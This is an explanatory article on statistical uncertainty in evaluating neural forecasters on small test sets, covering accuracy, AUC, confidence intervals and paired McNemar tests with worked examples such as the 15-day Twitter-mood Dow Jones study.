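# Why small test sets make comparisons of neural forecasters unreliable

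## How forecasters are tested, and what accuracy and AUC measure

A forecaster is a model that states, before anyone knows the outcome, what will happen or how likely it is. A neural forecaster does this with a neural network, a program containing many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using past examples. Neural forecasters range from small networks that predict tomorrow's exchange rate to large language models that manage simulated share portfolios. A big enough network can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly, so a good fit to those examples is weak evidence of skill. Researchers therefore score and rank models on a held-out test set, which consists of cases they kept out of training and tuning. The ranking's reliability depends heavily on the number of test cases, which is often small in forecasting.

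### Splitting a series by date

Researchers normally split a time series by date, rather than drawing test cases at random as they usually can with photographs or patient records. They train the model on the oldest stretch. They use the next stretch, the validation set, to tune the model by choosing settings such as the size of the network or when to stop training. The most recent stretch is the test set.

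*DPAL* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, splits its data in a typical way. It divides a daily market series, running from May 2012 to the end of 2025, in the ratio 7:1:2, which gives 2,399 days for training, 344 for validation and 685 for testing. It also rescales all the data using statistics from the training period alone, because an average over the whole series would leak information about the test years into training.

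The order of the days matters because neighbouring days share information. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) tested forecasts on pure noise, which cannot be predicted. Shuffling the days, which put test days right beside training days, produced an apparent correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes. Keeping the test days in unbroken blocks reduced it to 0.004.

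Testing a forecaster only on data that comes after its training data limits how long the test can be. Li proves that under this rule, the smallest share of the series used for training plus the share used for testing cannot exceed 1. Random splits avoid this limit, because a researcher can train on four fifths of the data five times and test on a different fifth each time. In one year of daily prices, about 250 trading days, a test share of 20% is 50 days, and every day added to the test is taken from the training of a model that needs a lot of data. More test days would make the score steadier, but researchers are tempted to keep those days for training.

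Language models are trained on text about much of the past, including news about the prices they are supposed to forecast, so a clean test has to start after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test can cover only the history since that date. For a recent model this may be a few months. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for language models that trade shares, uses ten short windows of about 43 trading days each and one long window of 548 trading days. Only one of the short windows falls entirely after the cutoff of the benchmark's main model. The other nine rely on masking to keep what the model remembers from training out of the result. Live testing removes the problem of remembered prices, but each day of data takes a day to collect. *LiveTradeBench* (2025)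 ran 21 language models for 50 days.

### Accuracy and AUC on ten forecasts

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the forecaster gets right. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten trading days a score from 0 to 1, which is its stated probability that the market will rise that day. A score of 0.5 or higher counts as a forecast of "up".

| Day | Score | Forecast | Outcome | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
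| 1 | 0.58 | up | up | yes |
| 2 | 0.69 | up | down | no |
| 3 | 0.81 | up | up | yes |
| 4 | 0.38 | down | down | yes |
| 5 | 0.55 | up | up | yes |
| 6 | 0.46 | down | up | no |
| 7 | 0.74 | up | up | yes |
| 8 | 0.27 | down | down | yes |
| 9 | 0.55 | up | down | no |
| 10 | 0.66 | up | up | yes |

Seven of the ten forecasts are correct, so the accuracy is 70%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", depends only on how the scores rank the days, not on the cut at 0.5. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of up days that the forecaster labels "up" against the share of down days that it wrongly labels "up", as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area under this curve is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case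 (here, an up day) gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Each pair of a positive and a negative case gets 1 point if the positive case has the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The AUC is the average over all such pairs.

Here the six up days are the positive cases and the four down days the negative cases, which makes 24 pairs. Each row below compares one up day with all four down days. The column headings are the down days' scores.

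| Up day (score) | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.27 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 (0.81) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Day 7 (0.74) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Day 10 (0.66) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Day 1 (0.58) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Day 5 (0.55) | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| Day 6 (0.46) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The points add up to 18½, and 18½ divided by 24 is 0.77.

AUC measures only ranking, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the same ten scores an accuracy of 60%, and lowering it to 0.4 gives 80%, but the AUC stays at 0.77. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, although the resulting probabilities are absurd. In the ten-day example, this would turn every forecast into "down" and cut the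 accuracy to 40%. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the test outcomes has used the test set for tuning, so it is no longer held out.

### What the score has to beat

An accuracy of 70% or an AUC of 0.77 means little without a baseline, the score of a simple rule that requires no skill. In the example, the market rose on six of the ten days, so a rule that always forecasts "up" has an accuracy of 60%, and the forecaster got only one more day right. The no-skill AUC is 0.5, whatever the mix of up and down days. In the example, a rule that gives every day the same score ties in all 24 pairs and earns 12 of the 24 points.

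For forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's price, the simplest baseline is the naïve forecast, which repeats the last known value. A surprising number of neural forecasters do worse than it does. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, tested it on a set of exchange rates that many machine-learning papers use. For forecasts up to 720 days ahead, its mean squared error (the average of the squared misses, so lower is better) was 0.817. Autoformer, a neural network designed for long-range forecasting, had an error of 1.447 in its own paper and 1.552 when Hewamalage and colleagues ran it again. Another network, FiLM, had a published error of 0.727, which is better than the naïve forecast, but Hewamalage and colleagues got errors between 1.100 and 1.491 in five attempts to reproduce it. They concluded that FiLM's published win was most likely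 due to chance.

### The measured score and the true score

The FiLM case depends on the difference between a model's score on a test set and the score it would reach on unlimited cases of the same kind. Users want the second score, but nobody can observe it, and rankings tend to hide the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which is about exams for language models, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool. The true score is the average over the pool, and the measured score is an estimate of it. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction in AI 800-3, between "benchmark accuracy" (on the questions in the test) and "generalized accuracy" (on the wider universe of similar questions).

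For a forecaster, the pool is the hypothetical set of all days that might have occurred under the same conditions. But conditions change, and no calculation on test days from a calm spring can show how the model would do in a crash. The statistics below account only for chance in which days are drawn from one pool, not for changes in conditions.

The standard error is the typical distance between a score measured on a sample and the true score. For accuracy it has a short formula. With measured accuracy p on n independent cases,

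standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ).

For the ten days, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.145, so an accuracy of 70% on ten forecasts is typically off by about 14 or 15 percentage points in either direction. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Raschka explains in a tutorial that if one drew a very large number of samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not. For the ten days, the interval runs from about 42% to 98%, which includes both the accuracy of the always-up baseline and the 50% expected from a coin toss.

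That range is only approximate, because the method assumes a large number of cases. In Raschka's own demonstration, the model classifies 22 of 23 flowers correctly, and the method gives an interval from 87% to 104%, which Raschka cuts off at 100%.

AUC also has a standard error. Hanley and McNeil calculated it for a reader who had rated brain scans of 109 patients, 51 of them with disease. The AUC was 0.893 and the standard error 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.96. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their test had 894 patients, and the interval is 0.89 to 0.93, about a third as wide.

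### How short published tests are

Some forecasting tests are very short. A much-cited forecast of the Dow Jones index from the mood of Twitter posts was tested on 15 trading days. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Of these, 75 contain a trading test, and 69 of those state the test window, the period from which the test cases come. The median window is 12 months. A quarter of the windows are about six months or shorter (18 papers), and a quarter are three years or longer. Of the 54 papers that state how many assets they trade, 20 use ten or fewer, often single stocks traded one at a time.

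Before coding any paper for the audit, Zhang fixed the list of papers, the ten things to record about each, the analysis script and five hypotheses, one of which was that the median test window would be 12 months or less. Language models did the coding. Each entry had to include a word-for-word quotation, which a script checked against the paper. A second coder went through 18 randomly chosen papers without seeing the first results, and the two coders agreed on the length of the test window to within 10% in 94% of those papers.

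The 91 papers come from one curated collection of 233, so the shares describe that collection and may not describe the field. The quotation check confirms that the quoted words exist, but not that the language model interpreted them correctly. Zhang also builds and sells research tools in this area and stands to gain if readers conclude that the usual practice is poor, a conflict that the paper discloses. But the codes, quotations and script are public, so anyone can redo the counts. Window length is also one of the easier things to find in a paper, so I expect these figures to hold up better than the audit's more subjective ones.

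Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller review of 18 studies of language-model trading. Ten of the studies used real market prices and gave full dates for their tests, and in 8 of those 10, the longest continuous test lasted less than 365 days. They chose the studies by hand to compare designs, so this proportion can't be generalized to the field. The two reviews may well include some of the same papers. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), which re-tests such strategies on two decades of data, also describes most earlier evaluations as limited to short periods and few stocks.

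Zhang's figures show that test windows of half a year or less are common in that collection. Six months hold about 125 trading days and twelve months about 250, so the figures do not show that the typical trading paper tests on 30 or 50 days. The number of forecasts in a window also depends on how often the model makes one. MarketSenseAI, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues reviewed, issues its signals at the end of each month, so a twelve-month test contains twelve forecasts per stock.

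## How far accuracy strays by chance on a few dozen forecasts

In a test of n forecasts, each forecast accounts for 1/n of the accuracy. With twelve forecasts, that is 8.3 percentage points. On a 30-day test it is 3.3 points, so 19 correct days give an accuracy of 63.3% and 20 give 66.7%, with no possible score in between. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the score up or down. Its formula, which the previous section used without proof, comes from the mathematics of coin tosses.

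### From coin tosses to the standard error

A fair coin tossed 30 times gives 15 heads on average, but it gives exactly 15 only 14% of the time. If each head scores 1 and each tail 0, the average score is ½, so every toss misses the average by ½, and the squared miss is ¼. When the tosses are independent, these squared misses add up to an average squared miss of 7.5 for the count of heads. The typical miss is the square root of 7.5, or 2.7 heads, which is 9.1 percentage points over 30 tosses.

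A forecaster with true accuracy p behaves like a biased coin. With probability p the forecast is correct, scores 1 and misses the average by 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, scores 0 and misses the average by p. The average squared miss is therefore

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p).

If each forecast has probability p of being correct, the number of correct forecasts out of n independent ones has variance n × p × (1 − p). That number typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of the variance. Dividing this square root by n gives the standard error of the accuracy, √( p × (1 − p) / n ).

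In the accuracy range of most forecasters of market direction, the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of forecasts. The square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the accuracy, only falls from 0.50 for a coin toss to 0.46 at an accuracy of 70%. The table gives the results in percentage points for a forecaster whose true accuracy is 55%. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors.

| Forecasts | Worth of one forecast | Standard error | 95% margin |
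|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7 | 12.8 | ±25.2 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 | ±17.8 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 6.4 | ±12.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 3.1 | ±6.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |

A forecaster that is right 55% of the time is 5 points better than a coin. The 95% margin of error on its measured accuracy doesn't shrink to 5 points until there are about 380 daily forecasts, or a year and a half of trading days.

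Over 30 days, the same forecaster gets fewer than half of its forecasts right 23% of the time, and so looks worse than a coin. It gets 20 or more right 13.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a coin. A score of 20 out of 30 is therefore fairly weak evidence of skill, because it is less than three times as likely from this forecaster as from a coin.

### Four intervals for 20 correct out of 30

In practice, the researcher knows the measured accuracy and has to estimate the true accuracy from it. Suppose a forecaster gets 20 of 30 days right. Several methods can turn this result into a 95% interval, and each involves different compromises.

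The textbook method, which the previous section applied to ten days, is the normal or Wald interval. For 20 correct forecasts out of 30, the standard error is 8.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from 49.8% to 83.5%. The method assumes that measured accuracies follow a bell curve, and it calculates the standard error from the measured accuracy itself. The second shortcut fails badly when the measured accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster that gets 30 out of 30 right has a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 days are too few to show that the forecaster is always right. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, rejects the normal interval for this reason and recommends the Wilson interval.

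The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, gives each candidate for the true accuracy its own standard error. A candidate p stays in the interval if the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

| 0.667 − p | ≤ 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / 30 ).

A true accuracy of 49% stays in, because the measured score is 17.7 points away and the allowance is 17.9. A true accuracy of 48% drops out, because the distance is 18.7 points and the allowance is still 17.9. Solving for the two end points gives, for k correct out of n and z = 1.96,

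centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √( k × (n − k) / n + z²/4 ).

For 20 correct forecasts out of 30, the centre is 64.8% and the half-width is 16.0 points, so the interval runs from 48.8% to 80.8%. The centre is lower than the measured 66.7%. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the calculation in effect adds about four invented cases, half right and half wrong, which pull the centre towards 50%.

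That suggests a shortcut for hand calculation, which is to add two correct and two wrong forecasts to the record and then use the normal formula. With 22 correct out of 34, the interval is 48.6% to 80.8%, almost the same as Wilson's. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) checked sample sizes up to 1,000 and concluded that this version performs better than both the normal and the original Wilson interval.

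The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is 47.2%, because a forecaster with that true accuracy would get 20 or more right in only 2.5% of tests. Its upper end is 82.7%, the accuracy at which a forecaster would get 20 or fewer right in 2.5% of tests. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy is, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

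The last method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each true accuracy was before the test. The prior here makes every value from 0% to 100% equally plausible. After 20 correct and 10 wrong forecasts, the plausibility of a true accuracy p is proportional to p²⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰, which gives the Beta distribution with parameters 21 and 11 (each count plus one). The middle 95% of this distribution, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 48.6% to 80.8%. If one accepts the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

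| Method | Interval for 20 out of 30 | Width in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 49.8% to 83.5% | 34 |
| Wilson | 48.8% to 80.8% | 32 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 47.2% to 82.7% | 36 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 48.6% to 80.8% | 32 |

All four intervals contain 50%, though the normal one only barely does. Their end points differ by less than 3 percentage points, while each interval is more than 30 points wide, so 30 days are too few for a precise measurement whichever method is used.

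The choice of interval matters more when the score is high. Anglin gives the example of a text classifier that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts. The normal interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%. For a perfect 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval's lower end is 88.6%, which is much more sensible than the normal interval's 100%.

### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

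An interval's reliability depends on its coverage, which nobody can check on a real test because the true accuracy is unknown. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked it by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The normal interval relies on the CLT, or central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. The paper is about language-model exams, which increasingly have only tens or hundreds of questions.

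The simulation used 100 true accuracies drawn at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each one, it generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. Intervals were computed for every test by several methods, at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. Repeating the simulation with five different random seeds changed the coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy, by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

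The normal intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely at every exam size. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem. A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed answers, with repeats allowed, computes the accuracy of each (here 10,000 times) and takes the middle 95% of the results. If all the observed answers are correct, every new sample is perfect too, and the interval again has no width. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage even on small exams, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for the accuracy of a single model. They found Clopper-Pearson safe but too wide.

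The 92.5% is an average over all true accuracies, including those near 0% and 100%, where the normal interval does worst, so it overstates the problem for a market-direction forecaster with a true accuracy near 50%. By direct binomial calculation, with 30 forecasts and a true accuracy of 55%, the normal, Wilson and Beta intervals contain the true value only when 12 to 21 forecasts are correct, which happens 93.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval also contains it at 11 and 22 correct, which raises its coverage to 97.4%. At a true accuracy of 50%, all four methods have 95.7% coverage. Coverage varies unevenly because the number of correct forecasts is a whole number, and no method can hit 95% exactly. Switching from the normal interval to Wilson's is well worth doing for a forecaster that gets 28 out of 30 right, but makes very little difference for one with a true accuracy near 55%.

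Bowyer and colleagues also simulated exams whose questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one text. A model that misreads the text tends to get all of its questions wrong, so the answers are not independent. Intervals that ignored the clusters had poor coverage on small exams, and so did intervals that used the usual correction, a standard error adjusted for clustering. Only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in had the right coverage at all sizes. Forecast results on neighbouring trading days can be dependent in the same way, which a later section covers.

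For two models that answer the same questions (the paired comparison covered in the next section), Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried did badly on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference that accounts for the pairing. However, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader set of simulations for tests of 15 to 100 cases. An adjusted normal interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, produced fewer false alarms and ran much faster. For the accuracy of one model, Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues in recommending the Wilson interval and advising against the bootstrap below 100 cases. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

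Bowyer and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the normal interval is good enough when its assumptions hold. They agree, but reply that nobody knows in advance how many cases are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large test sets. The second is that a Bayesian interval depends on its prior. They tested this by drawing the true accuracies from narrower ranges than the uniform prior assumes. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small test sets, which errs on the side of caution, but this error soon faded as the test sets grew. The third is computing time, but their slowest calculation took a fifth of a second.

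The first reply is convincing for a single accuracy, where Wilson's formula fits on one line. It is less convincing for clustered or paired data, where the Bayesian methods need a model of how the answers depend on each other and a simulation to fit it. Most researchers also aren't choosing between good and bad intervals, because they report none. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

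All these intervals also assume that the test cases were drawn at random. McDonald and Emami (2026) provide a check on real data in *WordPolo*, where they scored four language models on 50 word puzzles and on the full collection of 1,500 from which the 50 came.

| Model | Solved of 50 | 95% Wilson interval | Solved of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 29% to 56% | 35% |
| Qwen 3, reasoning off | 36% | 24% to 50% | 18% |
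| Llama 4 | 16% | 8% to 29% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 2% to 16% | 4% |

Three of the four full scores fall inside the intervals, but Qwen 3's does not, which casts doubt on McDonald and Emami's conclusion that the small set is generally representative. If Qwen 3 solves 18% of puzzles in general, it would solve 18 or more of 50 random ones only about once in 500 tries. McDonald and Emami picked the 50 puzzles by hand rather than at random, taking ten from each of five categories such as people and places, and their selection probably suited Qwen 3. It solves about half as many puzzles as GPT-4.1 on the full set, but almost as many on the small one. A forecaster's score can mislead in the same way if its test window falls in an unusual month.

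### One classifier, a thousand test sets

Many small studies report that a program can use brain scans to tell people with depression from healthy people with at least 80% accuracy. Yet when 49 teams competed on the task with a large independent test set, they reached only 60% to 65%. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) tested whether small samples could explain the gap.

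One study used scans of 934 patients and 934 healthy people. The researchers set aside a pool of 300, half of them patients, and used 1,254 of the others to train a linear support-vector machine, a simple program that separates two groups with a flat boundary. Testing it on the remaining 314 people gave a reliable estimate of its accuracy, 61%. The researchers then drew 1,000 random test sets from the pool at every size from 4 to 150 people. The classifier never changed, so any difference between two scores came from who happened to be in the test set.

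On test sets of 20 people, the accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. On sets of 100, it ranged from 51% to 79%. These are the highest and lowest scores from a thousand draws, and a single study would rarely score so far from the average. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average, is a fairer guide, and the standard error formula predicts it. The supplement to the preprint, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2019), lists the standard deviation for more test set sizes. It also gives an average score of about 66%, which the predictions below use.

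| People in test set | Lowest and highest accuracy | Standard deviation found | Formula | Formula for a pool of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% to 95% | 11 points | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 40% to 93% | 8 points | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| 60 | 47% to 83% | 6 points | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 51% to 79% | 4 points | 4.7 | 3.9 |

The agreement is close. (For sets of 20, the paper's main text gives 10 points and the supplement gives 11.) The last column corrects for overlap between the test sets. Two sets of 100 people from the same pool of 300 share about 33 people on average, so their scores differ less than those of two sets of entirely new people. The correction multiplies the standard error by √( (300 − n) / 299 ) and matters most for the larger sets.

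Flint and colleagues report that 13% of the sets of 100 reached an accuracy of 70% or more, but the binomial formula predicts only about 4% if the true accuracy is 61%. The likely explanation is that the pool of 300 happened to contain people who were easier to classify. The classifier got about 66% of the pool right, against 61% of the separate group. Each figure comes from roughly 300 people and has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a gap of 5 points or more between two such groups arises by chance about one time in five.

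If we start from 66% and allow for the overlap, the formula predicts that 18% of the sets score 70% or more and 12% score above 70%. The reported 13% is close to the second figure, so the supplement seems to leave out sets that land exactly on a threshold. The supplement also lists a 39% chance that a program guessing at random on ten people reaches an accuracy of 50% or more. The actual chance of five or more correct guesses is 62%, and the chance of six or more is 38%, which is close to the listed figure.

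Flint and colleagues drew all their test sets from the same 300 people, and the average stayed near 66% however many sets they drew. Repeated draws show how much small sets differ from that pool, but not how much the pool, itself a sample, differs from everyone else. Likewise, small sets drawn from a forecaster's whole test window don't show how much that window differs from other periods.

Two further checks by Flint and colleagues suggest that the spread comes from the size of the test set. First, they varied the number of people used for training and scored each model on a fixed set of 300. This simple classifier reached about its best accuracy when trained on as few as 30 people, and none of the models trained on 20 people reached 70%. Second, they tested a dummy model that ignored the scans and guessed. Its accuracy on sets of 30 people ranged from 23% to 73%. Chance lowers scores as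 often as it raises them, but a study with a disappointing score is less likely to be published, which may be why the small published studies look so good.

This example is classification rather than forecasting, since the people in the scans were already ill or healthy and the test had no order in time. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts because accuracy counts only right and wrong answers. It holds even if some days are easier to forecast than others, as long as the test days are drawn at random from the same mixture. But the formula also requires errors to be independent. One patient's diagnosis is unrelated to the next patient's, whereas a wrong forecast today may well make a wrong forecast tomorrow more likely. If so, accuracy on 30 days strays even further than the table for 55% suggests.

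## How one or two correct forecasts change a ranking

A ranking depends on the difference between two scores, and on a short test this difference is often only one or two correctly forecast days. The 15-day test of using Twitter posts to forecast the Dow Jones is a well-known example.

### Thirteen days against eleven

For *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) collected 9.85 million posts written by about 2.7 million people between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept the posts in which people described their own state, using phrases such as "I feel", and computed daily mood scores with two programs. OpinionFinder rates text as positive or negative. GPOMS, which they built, scores six moods: Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy.

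Bollen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the closing value of the Dow. The baseline version received only the index's values on the previous three days. Seven other versions also received mood scores for those days. They trained all the versions on data up to 28 November and tested them on 1 to 19 December. They report the accuracy of the up-or-down forecasts as a percentage, which is easy to convert into the number of days forecast correctly.

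| Mood inputs | Accuracy | Correct days out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 86.7% | 13 |
| Calm and Happy | 80.0% | 12 |
| None (baseline) | 73.3% | 11 |
| OpinionFinder | 73.3% | 11 |
| Calm and Kind | 73.3% | 11 |
| Calm and Alert | 60.0% | 9 |
| Calm and Vital | 60.0% | 9 |
| Calm and Sure | 46.7% | 7 |

The version with Calm made 13 correct forecasts, one more than the runner-up and two more than the baseline, which used no Twitter data. If two of those 13 forecasts had been wrong, it would have tied with the baseline. The winner also depends on the measure. Calm and Happy together had the lowest average percentage error in the predicted closing value, at 1.79%, compared with 1.83% for Calm alone and 1.94% for the baseline.

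The abstract gives the best accuracy as 87.6%, which is impossible on 15 days, because 13 correct days make 86.7% and 14 make 93.3%. The figure is probably 86.7% with two digits swapped. The 2011 journal version has 86.7% in its abstract but still has 87.6% in its discussion of statistical significance.

Bollen and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in the table to the content of the mood scores. They conclude that Calm improves the forecasts significantly and that adding Sure or Vital makes them worse, most likely because those scores contain no useful information. But the version with Calm and Vital got only two fewer days right than the baseline, a gap of 13 percentage points, which is about one standard error for a single accuracy measured on 15 days.

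### What the 0.32% measures

Bollen and colleagues checked whether luck could explain their best result. They calculated that someone tossing a coin for each of the 15 days would have a 0.32% chance of matching it. Of the 32,768 equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses, 105 contain exactly two wrong guesses, which is 0.32%.

This is the probability of exactly 13 correct guesses. A significance test should count every result at least as good as the observed one. Including 14 and 15 correct guesses raises the number of sequences to 121 and the probability to 0.37%. The correction is small here but matters a great deal in longer tests. In a thousand coin tosses, even the most likely result, exactly 500 heads, has a probability of only 2.5%.

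Bollen and colleagues also asked whether their test period just happened to be a lucky one. They counted 10.9 periods of 20 days in their data and calculated a 3.4% chance that at least one would produce such a score. They seem to have divided the number of weekdays by 20, although the test had only 15 trading days. The data contain about 14 periods of 15 days, and if each has a 0.37% chance of producing the score, the chance that at least one does is about 5%.

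A bigger problem is that the calculation compares the network with a coin. The paper claims that mood improves the forecasts, so the relevant comparison is with the same network without mood. That network got 11 days right. A coin does at least as well 5.9% of the time, so the baseline was already close to significant by this standard. The version with Calm received the same index values, so it may have benefited from whatever skill or luck the baseline had on those days.

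If the baseline's true accuracy is 11 out of 15 and adding Calm changes nothing, the version with Calm would still get 13 or more days right 19% of the time. This calculation also treats the baseline's accuracy as known, although it was estimated from the same 15 days. The 95% Wilson interval, recommended earlier for small tests, runs from 62% to 96% for 13 correct days and from 48% to 89% for 11. Each interval contains the other model's measured accuracy.

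Comparing the two intervals is only a rough check because it does not account for both models forecasting the same days. Surprising news may make both wrong, and a steady trend may help both. A paired comparison accounts for this by looking at the two models case by case.

### Counting only the days on which the models differ

Days on which both models are right, or both are wrong, add the same amount to both scores. Only the discordant cases, which one model gets right and the other wrong, can put one model ahead. Call a discordant day a win if only the new model is right, and a loss if only the old one is. The difference in accuracy is then

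(wins − losses) / number of days.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on discordant cases in 1947. If the two models are equally accurate, each discordant day is as likely to be a win as a loss, so the wins behave like heads in a series of coin tosses. The exact version of the test calculates how often a coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. With d discordant days, of which the model with fewer of them gets m, the two-sided p-value is

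p = 2 × (number of sequences of d tosses with at most m heads) / 2ᵈ,

or 1 if the formula gives more than that.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example with 20 cases. Only the new method is right on eight cases, and only the old one is right on one. Both are right on seven and both wrong on four, but the test excludes these eleven cases. It treats the other nine as tosses of a fair coin. Ten of the 512 possible sequences have at most one head, and doubling that for a two-sided test gives a p of 20/512, or 0.039. This is only slightly below the usual limit of 0.05, even though the new method's accuracy is 35 percentage points higher.

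The accuracies alone don't determine the result of the significance test. Raschka's *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes two comparisons on 10,000 cases, each between a model with 99.7% accuracy and one with 99.6%. In the first, only the better model is right on 11 cases and only the other is right on 1, which gives an exact p-value of 0.006. In the second, those counts are 25 and 15. The lead is again ten cases, but p is 0.15, because 40 fair coin tosses often split at least that unevenly.

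Bollen and colleagues don't report which days each network got right, but the totals leave only three possibilities. Count a win for the version with Calm when only it was right, and a loss when only the other network was right. The version with Calm was wrong on two days and right on two more days than the other network, so it had two wins and no losses, three wins and one loss, or four wins and two losses.

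| Only Calm version right | Only baseline right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 |

So the p-value for the effect of Calm on accuracy is at least 0.50. A net lead of two days cannot give a lower p-value, however long the test is. If two equally good models disagree on only two days, one of them will be right on both days half the time.

Five wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.063, and six give 0.031, so a result needs at least six wins to be significant at the 5% level. Each loss raises the number of wins needed.

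| Losses | Wins needed | Lead on 15 days | Lead on 30 days | Lead on 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| 1 | 8 | 47 points | 23 points | 14 points |
| 2 | 10 | 53 points | 27 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 12 | 60 points | 30 points | 18 points |

The largest gap in the Twitter study is six days, between 13 correct days with Calm and 7 with Calm and Sure. Even that gap is significant only if the weaker version was never right on a day when the stronger one was wrong. With one such day, p rises to 0.07.

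Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) consider the exact test too strict. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, they calculated how often several versions of the test find a difference where none exists, using 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and dependence between the two results. With 10 to 30 pairs and a nominal level of 5%, the exact test gave a false alarm in 0.9% of tests on average. A test that gives so few false alarms also misses many real differences. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using it at all and recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. They also accept McNemar's original version, which relies on the bell curve, for users who can tolerate slightly too many false alarms, up to 5.4% in the worst case.

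The choice between an exact p-value and a mid-p value can decide whether a result counts as significant at the 5% level. In one example, doctors tested 21 children for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the condition only afterwards and one only before. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

Their argument is persuasive, and with the mid-p version, five wins without a loss are enough for significance instead of six. The Twitter result is still not significant, because the mid-p value for the three possible splits ranges from 0.25 to 0.45. The original version gives 0.16 to 0.41.

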